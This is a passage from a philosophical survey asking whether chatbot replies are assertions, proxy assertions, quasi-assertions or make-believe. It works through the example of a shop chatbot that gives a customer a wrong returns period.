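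Their own tax letter example suggests otherwise. They imagine that the official has falsified the figures and the taxpayer owes nothing, and they say the official has then lied on behalf of the state. But the state was never committed to demanding that money. If a fraudulent letter can still be written on the state's behalf, speaking for the state must depend on whether the official was dealing with the right subject, as Lackey thinks, and not on whether the letter matched an existing commitment. A false sentence about returns from a shop's returns chatbot would then count as the shop's statement.

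Green and Michel doubt that their strategy extends to every speech act. A sincere apology requires regret, and they think that a machine without experiences could only apologise insincerely. The same goes for expressing sympathy. But a press officer can deliver a company's apology without feeling any regret herself, so if the machine is only a proxy, it is not obvious why its feelings should matter.

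Mitchell Green has since been more cautious about real systems. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, he takes no position on whether language models perform speech acts such as assertion. He argues only that they perform what J. L. Austin called phatic acts, which means uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. Someone can do this in Swahili by saying "Mbwa anabweka" (the dog barks) without knowing what it means, as long as she treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would not be a phatic act.

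### When a machine sounds like a speaker

A simpler view is that machine utterances are assertions because they sound like assertions and serve the same function for the listener. Green and Michel quote such an argument from the philosophers Freiman and Miller. An employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion. The same announcement from a computer sounds the same, has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way, so by this reasoning it should be an assertion too.

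Chirag Arora (2024) calls this approach functionalist and argues that it leads to theoretical and practical difficulties. He prefers to treat some machine utterances as proxy assertions, made on behalf of the people who designed or deployed the machine. Similarity alone cannot identify a speaker. If a prankster broke into the shop's website and typed the 60-day sentence into the chat window, the customer would have the same experience and get the same information, but the shop would not have told her anything.

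Arora also thinks earlier proxy accounts need refining, and his own requires much less of the machine. Williams and Bayne point out that it counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. Nickel's thermometer contributed too little to be a speech actant, and Traffic I had no objectives, but neither shortcoming seems to matter on Arora's account, which depends on how the machine is related to the people behind it. The shop put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, so the shop is the natural candidate for the speaker of the 60-day sentence. But Williams and Bayne think accounts like Arora's work only where a person or organisation has adopted an attitude of blanket endorsement towards the machine's outputs, and many general-purpose chatbots have no such principal.

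### Reliance, blame and complaints

People who ask a shop's chatbot about returns usually act on the answer, perhaps simply because they think it reliable, as they would with a departures board. But a customer deciding whether to open the box wants an answer she can hold the shop to, not just a good prediction of what it will do. She has that only if the shop stands behind the answer. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue more generally that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This may be too strong for a thermometer reading, but it seems right for a returns policy, since the policy is what the shop will stand by. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against the opposite mistake of holding people responsible for claims they never asserted, and the shop will say the customer is making this mistake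 if she holds it to the chatbot's answer.

The proxy view also partly explains why it would be odd for the customer to resent the chatbot, since she can blame the shop instead. But proxies can share the blame with their principals, like the estate agent who knowingly sells a defective house. If nobody should blame the chatbot, that is because it cannot take responsibility for anything, as Nickel says, which would be true even if it were not a proxy.

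Complaints are better evidence for this view. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, rejects the proxy view for chatbots that go on learning, but even he accepts it for purchases through Amazon's assistant Alexa. If a buyer receives socks instead of chocolate, Amazon owes the buyer an apology. A complaint by itself proves little, because people also complain to the manufacturer when a toaster burns the toast, and they don't think the manufacturer spoke through the toaster. But the toaster's owner wants a toaster that works, whereas the headphones customer wants the shop to do what the chatbot said it would do, not to repair the chatbot. Her demand makes sense only if she takes the chatbot's sentence to be the shop's word.

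### Must a proxy be an agent?

Garcia-Godinez thinks a proxy must have intentions, because both the proxy and the party it acts for have to do their parts intentionally. A shop that installs a chatbot may have done its part, but if the chatbot has no intentions, nobody has done the proxy's part. The shop would only have used the chatbot, as someone uses a map to show a friend where he lives.

*Authorship and ChatGPT* defends the other premise, that chatbots are not agents. It argues that the standard conception of agency requires beliefs, desires, intentions and the capacity to act for reasons, and that one can fully explain what ChatGPT does without supposing that it has any of these. The closest ChatGPT comes to pursuing a goal is following a rule of the form "if prompted to *V*, then *V*". That rule describes a system that answers one question at a time better than one that plans and carries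 out a long task, so the premise may weaken as chatbots change. The argument leaves open whether an AI could ever be an agent.

Defenders of the proxy view want something between a pen and a press officer, because the owner of a pen decides what it writes, but nobody at the shop decided on 60 days. They disagree about how much agency a proxy needs. Nickel requires only a narrow competence, like Lisa's in the flour store. This comparison makes the machine seem more like an agent than it is, because Lisa is a child with her own intentions who knows she is running an errand for her father. Green and Michel require objectives, which would make a RobotCop something like an agent, though it still might not be able to accept a role in Garcia-Godinez's sense. Arora requires no agency at all, as his example of a talking clock shows.

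Williams and Bayne, drawing on work by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, argue that neither a modest nor a demanding idea of a proxy works for chatbots. In the modest sense, a proxy is like someone who reads out another person's script and is only a conduit for what that person asserts. Treating chatbots this way leaves out everything that makes them seem different from a talking clock. In the demanding sense, a proxy is like a representative who is free to interpret her principal's position. She makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can hold her to account for unwarranted ones. This requires understanding and beliefs, so defenders of the proxy view would have to show that chatbots have these capacities, which the view was meant to make unnecessary.

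This is a serious difficulty for anyone who models chatbots closely on human spokespersons. It less clearly defeats Nickel's division between content and force, since a machine might settle what somebody is committed to without being a conduit or a representative. Lottery machines do this. A lottery company promises to pay whoever holds the number that is drawn, so when ball 17 drops, it owes the prize to the holder of ticket 17. The drum is not an agent, and it does not pass on a choice that anyone at the company made. However, the lottery company announced beforehand that it would pay on any number, and it knew which numbers were in the drum, whereas the headphones shop never promised to honour whatever figure its chatbot produced.

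## The view that machines make quasi-assertions

The headphones shop has some reason to deny that it told the customer 60 days, but she still read what looked exactly like an answer, in a place where people go for answers. One response is to ask what the machine did, rather than look for a person behind the sentence. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) hold that some machines make quasi-assertions, or quasi-testimony. They use "assertion" interchangeably with "testimony", the usual word in epistemology (the study of knowledge) for telling people things.

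Most epistemologists hold that only people testify, which made talking machines an awkward subject for them. Elizabeth Fricker contrasts human testimony with fuel gauges and tree rings, which carry information without telling anyone anything. Automated train announcements fit neither group. Fricker calls them "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements, but no person is making them. Yet she grants that a traveller who discovers that a machine is reading out the departure times keeps all her grounds for believing them. According to Fricker, what matters is that the announcement relays something known. Freiman and Miller ask who knows it. The airline's staff may know the timetable, but if a computer has just calculated that a flight will be 25 minutes late, perhaps nobody knows this until the loudspeaker announces it.

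### Between Latour and Sosa

One way to include the loudspeaker is to stop distinguishing between people and things. The French sociologist Bruno Latour did this with his "symmetry principle", which denies that intentional human action differs in principle from causal relations in the material world. A speed bump slows traffic just as a police officer does, and Latour complained that sociologists noticed only the officer. He also described laboratory objects as giving testimony, and thought them more reliable than people because they have no will. Freiman and Miller welcome the attention to machines but reject the principle. Even Edwin Sayes, a sympathetic reader of Latour, accepts only a weak form of the claim that things are full-blown actors. One can agree that instruments help to explain what happens without calling everything they produce testimony.

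Ernest Sosa also removes the distinction between speakers and instruments, but by treating speakers as instruments. He thinks we learn from a speaker, as from a thermometer, because the output reliably tracks the truth, and that it matters little whether anyone asserted it. Freiman and Miller object that people often say false things, so if knowledge from testimony required testimony to be generally reliable, we would have no such knowledge. This objection seems hasty, since Sosa could reply that we learn only from speakers who are reliable on the subject at hand.

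Their objection about instruments is better. Sosa treats an instrument's reliability as a plain fact about it, but instruments are reliable because people follow rules for building, calibrating, maintaining and using them. No clock ticks at a perfectly steady rate, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures derives standard time from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, and its staff recalibrate clocks that drift too far from the others. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists had to work out which to trust. These rules are why it makes sense to say that a clock, unlike a tree ring, ought to be right.

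### The definition

According to Freiman and Miller, a linguistic output of a machine or instrument is quasi-testimony in a given context of use if and only if:

- the machine "has been designed and constructed to produce this output";
- it does so in a manner that "sufficiently resembles testimony phenomenologically", which means that receiving the output is much like being told something by a person;
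- the output is "in conformity with an epistemic norm" that is "parasitic on, or sufficiently similar to" the norm that governs testimony in the same context, or would govern it.

Williamson's knowledge norm is one example of an epistemic norm.

An MRI image is not quasi-testimony because it is not linguistic. A radiologist may learn about a tumour from it, but she does so by interpreting a picture. A photograph is not quasi-testimony either, but the date and time printed in its corner can be. Although "12 06 2019 14:35" is just a row of digits, people immediately read it as they would a person's statement that the photograph was taken at that date and time. For Freiman and Miller, a measurement that takes skill to interpret likewise does not count, but one that anybody can read straight off the display may. They add that settling such cases requires empirical research into how people experience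 and check the output.

The clearest case is the airport loudspeaker, where a computer can make the same announcement as an employee. The resemblance helps passengers recognise what kind of message they are hearing and what standard it should meet.

Nickel and Billy Wheeler, a philosopher who writes about testimony from robots, would exclude such simple announcements because they think a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere. Wheeler's reason is that trusting someone, as opposed to merely relying on them, involves being aware that they could deceive you. Freiman and Miller accept that machines can mislead by design. An engineer told them that the recorded message "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will stop callers from hanging up. But they see no good reason to say that an employee asserts something over the loudspeaker and a computer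 does not, merely because the employee could have been lying.

They think their definition preserves what was right about Wheeler's requirement, because it allows for an attitude they call quasi-trust. Someone who merely relies on a thing expects it to work because it has worked before, whereas quasi-trust rests on the expectation that the output ought to be right. If the loudspeaker gives the wrong gate, passengers lower their estimate of its accuracy and also think it should have given the right one. The headphones customer can think this about the chatbot even if she has never used it before and has no track record to judge it by.

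It is less clear that quasi-trust is an attitude towards the machine. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine accountable for the epistemic value of its outputs. Freiman himself, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), recommends tracing questions of trust back to the people and institutions behind a technology, much as someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. On that view, the customer's quasi-trust in the chatbot is ultimately trust in the shop. It could still differ from her trust in a sales assistant, because she need not assume that anyone at the shop has considered her question.

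### Four differences between people and machines

Freiman and Miller say "quasi" because they see four differences between human and machine assertion. First, machines are not imaginative or playful. A flight attendant can joke that anyone caught smoking in the lavatory will have to leave the aircraft immediately, but in 2020 machines could neither make nor understand such jokes. Second, machines kept to scripts and to the contexts their programmers had in mind. Google Duplex, which booked restaurant tables by telephone in a human-sounding voice, would probably have struggled with a question about anything else. Third, machines make different mistakes from people. A computer once charged a man $81 billion for a tank of petrol, which any cashier would have known was absurd. Finally, machines lack the moral worth that human speakers have.

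The first two differences no longer exist. Chatbots in 2026 make puns, can explain why the flight attendant's remark is funny, and can switch from tax law to goulash in one conversation without a script for either.

Machines still make different errors from people, though the difference has changed. A current chatbot would probably question the $81 billion bill. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a post on a statistics blog, remarks that frontier models can find errors that researchers and their co-workers miss. But chatbots also invent quotations, complete with page numbers, and present them as confidently as they do arithmetic. Careful people seldom do this. The headphones error is harder to catch than the petrol bill because it is plausible, whereas a customer would have questioned a figure of 60,000 days.

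Moral worth is the difference between human and machine speakers most likely to remain, although whether any AI system has it is now disputed. Unlike the other differences, it concerns the speaker rather than the speech. For example, a wrong gate number sends passengers to the wrong gate regardless of the moral worth of its source.

Freiman and Miller expected the differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran code, however fast their processors became. This was a mistake, since chatbots are digital machines that run code. But Freiman and Miller accepted that they might be wrong, and said that the notion of quasi-testimony would need rethinking if machines came to make unscripted and playful assertions, move between contexts, monitor their errors intelligently or develop a consciousness that gave them moral worth. By that standard, it needs rethinking now. The loss of scripts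 matters most, because the wording of the definition suits scripted machines.

### Replies that nobody designed

Nobody designed the chatbot to produce the 60-day sentence, so the words "this output", taken literally, exclude that sentence from quasi-testimony. They also exclude nearly everything else chatbots produce, including correct answers.

But this literal reading would also exclude the timestamp, since no camera maker designed a camera to print 14:35 on 12 June. The same can be true of station announcements, which, as Freiman notes, software may assemble by filling the gaps in "The train from X will enter platform Y in Z minutes". So Freiman and Miller presumably had in mind machines designed to produce outputs of a certain kind. Green and Michel's notion of verbal signaling likewise covers sentences that nobody foresaw.

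It is hard to say which kind. With a template it is easy, because the person who wrote it knew that every result would be a train announcement. A chatbot's sentence belongs to many kinds at once. The 60-day sentence is a piece of English text, an answer about returns, and a wrong answer about returns. "English text" is too broad, since it also includes fairy tales. "Wrong answers about returns" is too narrow, since nobody designed the chatbot to give those. "Answers about returns" seems right, because the shop put the chatbot on its website to give them.

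A general-purpose chatbot has no such job, but its training may play the same role. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a language model without fine-tuning does not produce outputs with descriptive functions, roughly the function of describing how things are. Models fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may produce such outputs, though Butlin and Viebahn do not think this is enough for assertion. It would still help the defender of quasi-assertion, because this training shapes a model's replies in general, so a particular reply could have a descriptive function even if no one foresaw that reply.

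But the same model also writes fairy tales. Williams and Bayne observe that people worry less about a chatbot's false statements when the prompt asked for a short fictional story. So whether a sentence is a quasi-assertion depends partly on what the user asked for, not only on the model's design. Freiman and Miller's phrase "in a given context of use" allows for this, though their examples suggest they had in mind contexts like an airport rather than the previous line in a conversation.

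The epistemologist Sanford Goldberg raises an objection that speaking of kinds does not answer. The makers of a thermometer may vouch for its general reliability, but they do not vouch for the particular reading of 38.2°C that a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. If Penny tells him that the clinic is open, she vouches for exactly that. Freiman and Miller reply with a story in which Constable Azoulay, out on patrol, asks a paperboy how his wife Betty is. The question passes from the paperboy to a woman hanging out her laundry, then to a neighbour, and then to Betty, whose answer, "I'm fine," comes back the same way. If the constable objects that she was ill in bed that morning, the paperboy can fairly answer that he is only passing on what he heard. So people can testify without vouching for what they say, and the lack of such a guarantee does not set machines apart.

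This is a good reply for a gate announcement, where an employee may have typed in the gate number. It helps much less with the headphones, because nobody said 60 days, whereas Betty did say that she was fine. The chatbot is more like a paperboy who asks nobody and comes back with "She's fine, Constable" because that is what people usually say. He has still told the constable something, though he should not have.

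### False and baseless replies

The lazy paperboy has broken any plausible norm of testimony. Freiman and Miller's definition covers only outputs "in conformity with" such a norm, so it seems to exclude a machine that breaks the norm in the same way. If the norm is truth or knowledge, no false output can be quasi-testimony. A more lenient norm, such as having reasonable grounds, would allow some false outputs, like a gate announcement that was out of date because an employee had just moved the flight. It would still exclude the 60-day sentence, which was based only on what other shops usually do.

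This would be a strange result, because a person who breaks Williamson's rule has still asserted something, and others can criticise her for it. If defective outputs are not quasi-assertions, the customer cannot complain that the chatbot quasi-asserted something baseless, and the theory does not cover the outputs that cause most of the trouble.

Freiman and Miller cannot have intended this. They say that people who read a timestamp know it can be false, and they describe their condition as holding outputs to norms, which only makes sense if outputs can violate those norms. The condition could instead require that the makers designed the machine to produce outputs that conform. A camera whose clock is an hour slow could then still produce quasi-testimony. But the call centre's designers never intended "third in line" to be accurate, so that message would no longer count as quasi-testimony,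 even though callers take it as a statement about the queue and have good reason to object when it is false.

A better repair requires only that the norm apply to the output, whether or not the output conforms. Williams and Bayne quote Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. A player who moves a bishop like a rook breaks those rules, but they don't apply to a toddler who pushes the bishop along the same squares. On this reading, the slow camera, the call centre's message and the 60-day sentence are all quasi-assertions that break the norm. Green and Michel's tree frogs are a precedent, since the harmless mutant's colours are still a signal, though a false one.

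Freiman and Miller do not require a machine to accept or understand anything, so something other than the machine's acceptance of the rules must put the norm in force. Goldberg, in later work that partly retracts his earlier view, suggests that the norms guiding the makers of instruments give users legitimate expectations. In the headphones case, the shop created such an expectation when it put the chatbot on its returns page. This answer is sensible, but it brings the theory closer to the proxy view than one might expect, since the output is subject to a norm only because of what the shop did. Proponents of the two views can still disagree about whether the shop told the customer 60 days, since one can set the rules for an utterance without making it, as a football league does when it sets the rules by which people judge a referee's offside calls.

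With both repairs, a machine's output is a quasi-assertion if people designed the machine to produce outputs of a kind that resembles assertion, and if a norm modelled on a norm of assertion applies to outputs of that kind in the context. This definition leaves open which norm that should be.

Freiman notes that he and Miller did not develop quasi-testimony further, and he has since proposed a new concept, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must express a proposition or allow people to infer one. An AI must have generated it, and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must also resemble receiving a similar message from a person. In one of his examples, a virtual assistant called Helen could report that health workers had administered 2,414,347,324 doses of COVID-19 vaccine as of 21 June 2021, though no human had thought of that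 specific sentence.

The 60-day sentence qualifies as AI-testimony, since Freiman's conditions mention neither design nor norms. He requires truth only for gaining knowledge from AI-testimony, so a false reply can still be AI-testimony, though nobody gains knowledge from it. However, pre-recorded station announcements do not qualify, although quasi-testimony was supposed to include them after Fricker had set them aside as fake testimony. And without a norm, the concept does not explain why the customer is entitled to think that the chatbot's answer should have been right.

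### What "quasi" means

Green and Michel read Freiman and Miller as holding that quasi-assertion is a type of assertion, and read their comparison between the employee and the loudspeaker as an argument that the computer asserts. They ask what the word "quasi" adds if the argument works. They also think the argument begs the question, because it assumes that function and the listener's experience are what matter. Someone who thinks that asserting requires intentions, and doubts that machines have any, will deny that assumption.

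The complaint about the word "quasi" is fair. A quasi-assertion could be a kind of assertion, as a folding chair is a kind of chair, or it could only resemble one, as a decoy duck resembles a duck. Freiman and Miller write that instruments do assert but do so differently from humans, which suggests the first reading. They also ask why these outputs are quasi-testimony "rather than genuine testimony", which suggests the second. The philosopher Christopher Green, whom they discuss, would drop the prefix. He argues that two beliefs belong in the same category if they have the same content and status, come from the same ability in the hearer and feel the same to her, and that "machine testimony really is testimony".

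A defender of quasi-assertion would do best to leave open whether machines can assert as well as quasi-assert. The defender then needs the loudspeaker comparison only to show that a capacity for insincerity is not what separates the two announcements, which is why Freiman and Miller introduced it. The defender no longer has to use it to prove that the computer asserts, and so does not beg the question about intentions.

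The prefix also needs a new meaning now that most of the four differences have disappeared or weakened. Freiman and Miller hope the term will help researchers in fields with different views of machines talk to one another, but this is a reason to share a word and doesn't explain what the word means. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. "Quasi" could mark the outputs that satisfy some conceptions and not others, although quasi-assertion would then be hard to distinguish from proto-assertion.

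A more distinctive meaning would build on the difference in moral worth. When a person carelessly asserts something false, people can criticise both the statement and the speaker. When the chatbot answers "60 days", they can likewise criticise the answer as false and baseless, but blaming the chatbot would be pointless. On this interpretation, a quasi-assertion is an output that people can criticise as they would an assertion, but whose source cannot take responsibility for it. The customer at the counter could explain what was wrong with the chatbot's answer, but she would need a further argument to show that the shop owes her a refund.

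## The view that chatbot statements are make-believe

Fictionalists think the chatbot told the customer "60 days" only in the way that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A character in a game of make-believe told her, but nobody actually did. The most developed version of this view, Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), starts from a puzzle about meaning.

### The Problem of Bot Speech

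Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something, yet most theories of what gives words their meaning imply that the reply means nothing. Mallory calls this the Problem of Bot Speech. On some of these theories, a word refers to a thing only if the right causal chain connects the speaker to it, perhaps a chain of people who each intend to use the word as others used it. Theories in Grice's tradition require the speaker to have communicative intentions. Others require the speaker to follow conventions, which involves being able to do otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention because people could drive on the right, but a program supposedly can't choose its output any more than a heart can choose whether to pump blood.

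Discoveries about what goes on inside language models would not answer these arguments, which are about the text the models produce. Similarly, a parrot's brain may represent the things around it even if the parrot's words mean nothing.

Mallory doubts that people who find meaning in a chatbot's text are deluded. The classic evidence for delusion is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that parodied a psychotherapist, mostly by repeating what patients typed and asking how it made them feel. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR, the character that ELIZA played, she asked him to leave the room. He saw this as "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory argues that if she had really taken DOCTOR for a person, she would have believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching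 the computer off at night. More probably, she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague watching, and she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

Mallory thinks it more plausible that people who talk to chatbots are going along with a pretense than that they suffer from mass delusion. Some users describe themselves this way. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user of a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead person, who said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". The philosopher Tom Roberts finds further support in the way people can be deeply attached to a chatbot and still have no qualms about wiping its memory (Neuroscience News, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*). They would presumably hesitate if they believed it was a friend.

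### How a pretense can lead to true beliefs

Mallory borrows his theory of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In Walton's sense, something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. A prop is an object that helps settle what they are supposed to imagine, and principles of generation are the rules that connect facts about the prop to facts in the game. Voinea and colleagues give the example of children playing doctor with a cup as the stethoscope. If the cup has rolled under the sofa, the doctor in the game has lost her stethoscope, even if none of the children has noticed. The real Baker Street is a prop in the Holmes stories. Because the street is near Regent's Park, it is fictional that Holmes lived near the park, whether or not Conan Doyle wrote this.

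An object can be a prop in make-believe even if nobody made it for that purpose. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears" and the rest of a story. People could enjoy the story, and laugh or cry at it, while knowing that no one had written it.

With a chatbot, the text on the screen is the prop. The principle of generation is roughly that when a sentence appears as a reply, users are to imagine that a character has said what a person would mean by it. The character is distinct from the software. Siri, for example, has remained the same character while engineers replaced the programs underneath.

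This explains how people can treat the text as meaningful, but not how they can learn from it. To explain the learning, Mallory uses Walton's distinction between make-believe that people enjoy for its content and make-believe that they use to find out about the props or the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants the listener to imagine a boot, but only in order to find Crotone. Similarly, suppose a phone produces the words "The film is on at 8pm". Its owner imagines that Siri has said so, and tells a friend, "Siri says the film is on at 8." Taken literally, this is false, since there is no Siri to say anything. But the friend wants to know when the film starts, so she discards the assumption that Siri is a speaker and keeps the information that the film starts at 8. Philosophers of language have worked out formal accounts of this step,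 including Daniel Hoek and Stephen Yablo's "exculpature", so called because it excuses the speaker from the false assumption.

The friend now has a true belief, but whether it counts as knowledge depends on how reliable the phone is. Mallory compares chatbots to pocket calculators, which people also treat as answering questions. People can trust a calculator's answers because the display reliably matches what they would write if they did the sum correctly by hand. They can play much the same game of make-believe with a Ouija board as with Siri, but nothing connects the board's letters to the facts. So the pretense explains what the customer took the 60-day sentence to mean, and the sentence misled her because nothing reliably connected it to the shop's policy.

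Pretending, in Walton's sense, only requires following the rules about what to imagine, which may take no effort. So it is a weak objection that people who buy train tickets from a chatbot don't remember pretending anything. A better objection is that there may be no puzzle to solve. If Stone and Stojnić are right that a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary English meaning, nobody has to pretend that it does. But a fictionalist could accept this and limit the pretense to force. The sentence would really mean that the user has 60 days, but it would be make-believe that anyone told her so. This weaker version seems more defensible than Mallory's, and it is enough to answer the question of who is speaking.

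### Robots as depictions

Clark and Fischer (2023) give a similar account of robots in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*. In their example, a visitor can point at Michelangelo's *David* and say "That is marble", "That is a statue" or "That is David preparing to slay Goliath", and each remark is correct about something different. Likewise, they say, a robot's machinery serves as a prop that depicts a character.

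People switch quickly between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. In one recorded encounter in Denmark, a robot named Smooth offered a woman a glass of water and said "Cheers!" in English. She raised the glass and said "Cheers" back, then turned to her companions and spoke Danish in front of it, which would have been rude in front of a person. In another study, 90 children and teenagers met a robot called Robovie. Asked afterwards, 60 per cent said Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said a person could sell Robovie. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the first question and the machine in the second. "The chatbot told me 60 days" may be ambiguous in the same way.

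People who meet a robot imagine its character in their own world, rather than imagining themselves in the character's world as readers of a novel do. The character can therefore do real things. When the robot Asimo kicks a ball to somebody, the ball and the kick are real. Some critics concluded that robots must be real social agents, since the robot Smooth really did hand over a drink. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that their model predicts real achievements of this kind. But this doesn't settle whether the character can really assert something, because asserting may require intentions or responsibility, which kicking a ball does not.

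Some of their evidence is awkward for Mallory, because not everybody plays along with the pretence. When the robot dog Aibo asked "How are you?", one participant paused for two seconds and said, "Go straight." About half the visitors to a robot receptionist typed their question without a greeting, treating it, as the study put it, more like an "information kiosk". These visitors could still learn where to go. A fictionalist about meaning can insist that they were at least pretending that the robot's output consisted of words. A fictionalist about force has less to say, because it is not clear that someone reading an information kiosk imagines that anybody is telling them anything.

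### Models as role-players

Fictionalists describe what users do, whereas the idea that a language model plays a character is about what the model does. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor, because it has not studied a part in advance. At each point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and the model maintains a probability distribution over them. Each word the software draws rules some of them out. If the customer had asked for the reply again, the same instructions might have produced an assistant who said 30 days. So before the figure appeared, there may have been no fact about what the assistant "believed" the limit to be.

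On his page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan recommends saying that chatbots play a role, because this lets people use ordinary psychological words about them without taking the words literally. A human actor playing Hamlet, though, knows that he isn't Hamlet and intends the audience to imagine that he is. If a chatbot played a role in this sense, it would already have the sort of intentions that are in dispute. The phrase has to mean something less demanding, such as producing the words that a certain character would be likely to produce.

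Recent work gives the user a larger part in making the character. Voinea and colleagues call chatbot text a responsive prop, since what users type changes it. They describe Ayrin, a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and specified his personality. ChatGPT then built on a fantasy she had shared by adding that Leo had two other lovers, so it is hard to name a single author of that detail. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines the conversations of a user called Brooks with a ChatGPT character called Lawrence. The exchanges followed plots familiar from science fiction, and Brooks believed what Lawrence told him. The study suggests that the familiar plots helped to make the claims credible, when they might have put him on his guard.

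The claims that the user pretends, that the model plays a role and that the designer offers a prop are separate, and any of them can be true without the others. Brooks's chatbot played a role, but Brooks was not pretending, at least about the claims that mattered. The reader of Walton's rock pretends, although nobody designed the rock. Character.AI offers its chatbots as props when it warns beside the text box that "everything Characters say is made up", but a lonely teenager may not treat them that way. The headphones shop gave its chatbot a role by calling it a friendly assistant, but it put the chatbot on the returns page to inform customers and gave no hint that they were joining a game.

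### Users who are not playing

The customer might have thought she was typing to a human employee. Mallory accepts that such people are not engaged in make-believe but are mistaken, like someone who argues with a Twitter bot thinking it is a person. He compares them to a viewer of the film *Fargo* who wrongly thinks it is based on true events and also comes to believe, correctly, that Fargo is in North Dakota. He leaves open whether the belief about Fargo's location is knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means that make-believe explains only some cases of learning from chatbots. A customer who knows she is using a chatbot and one who doesn't may read the same reply and form the same belief about returns, and it would be odd if they formed it in quite different ways.

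Medical advice raises a different problem because people act on it. People watching *Hamlet* don't try to help Polonius, because they only imagine that he has been stabbed. But suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a painkiller with his blood pressure tablets, reads that he can, and takes both. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes users who affirm only in imagination that a chatbot is conscious. This falls short of belief because they don't rely on it in practical reasoning or planning. The man did rely on the advice, so he was not just imagining that the combination was safe.

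The fictionalist can reply that the user imagined a knowledgeable adviser telling him it was safe, but really believed that it was safe, as he might believe the figure on a calculator. This reply works if his confidence came from what he knew about the software. But if the adviser's calm and friendly manner persuaded him, he acted on a quality that existed only in the make-believe. According to Neuroscience News, Roberts warns that a chatbot's charm can lower people's guard in this way. Voinea and colleagues call such fictions "leaky" and blame designs that copy messaging apps and produce lines like "I missed you so much". Fictionalism can describe this problem but does not make it less serious. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots that express concern for their users.

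### A story inside the game

If a customer asks the shop's chatbot for a bedtime story, it may produce one in which a shopkeeper tells a dragon that opened headphones can be returned within 60 days. Nobody would take that line as the shop's returns policy, though they might if the chatbot said the same thing in reply to a question about returns. Williams and Bayne treat such contrasts as a reason to think that chatbots assert some things and do something else with others. If every reply is make-believe, the contrast may seem to disappear.

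A fictionalist can keep the distinction between answering a question and telling a story by putting one game inside another, like the play within *Hamlet*. In the outer game, the friendly assistant either answers a question or tells a story. Only in the inner game does a shopkeeper talk to a dragon. Users apply what they learn about returns in the outer game to the real world, but not the dragon's terms. Which conclusions they carry over depends on the question they are trying to answer. Mallory illustrates this with a calculator, whose display means one thing to someone doing a sum and another to someone looking for words it can spell upside down. The same account covers a chatbot that plays a pirate and is asked for real tide times. The pirate is made up, but the user wants to know when to launch a boat, and so relies on the tide times without taking the pirate to be real.

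So the view passes this test fairly well. It works less well for requests that mix fiction and fact, such as a historical novel with accurate dates, where the user may not have decided which sentences to believe.

### Williams and Bayne's objections

Williams and Bayne accept that fictionalism explains why talking to a chatbot feels like a conversation. Children who pretend a cardboard box is a fire engine get some of the feeling of fighting a fire, without anyone having to believe that the box can put fires out. But they object that fictionalism treats chatbots and calculators alike as props, differing only in how convincing they are. They think language models are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance, and cite the models' internal states that track truth and their ability to defend or withdraw a claim.

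Mallory can accept some of this. He separates what a network represents from what its text means, so he can allow that a model contains far more than a calculator does. A prop can also come close to the real thing. An actor who plays a surgeon might be halfway through medical school, and his operation on stage would still be pretend. But this reply has a limit, because an actor with enough training could really operate. Mallory restricted his theory to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and allowed that later ones might have intentions or follow conventions. So as models improve, fictionalists have to keep showing that the models still lack something essential to speech.

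On one view, scientists who use a model are also playing a game of make-believe, with equations as props, and Mallory thinks people learn from chatbots in a similar way. Another objection, from Williams and Bayne, is that if all scientific theories are fictional in this sense, the distinction between literal and fictional speakers becomes less clear, since our account of human speakers may be a theory too. Fictionalists can reply that using a fiction to study something doesn't make the thing fictional. A physicist can imagine a frictionless slope to learn about a real one. Fictionalists can then say that people literally assert things while chatbots do so only in the game, although they need some independent reason for this distinction. Mallory's reasons come from the theories of meaning he began with.

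Williams and Bayne add that fictionalism is an unattractive account of young children's speech, even though children's first words raise many of the same doubts about understanding and intention. A parent who hears "zoo!" does not merely pretend that the child has told her something. This is a fair reason not to treat every imperfect speaker's words as make-believe. But a toddler wants things and tries to communicate them, and whether a chatbot does so is in dispute.

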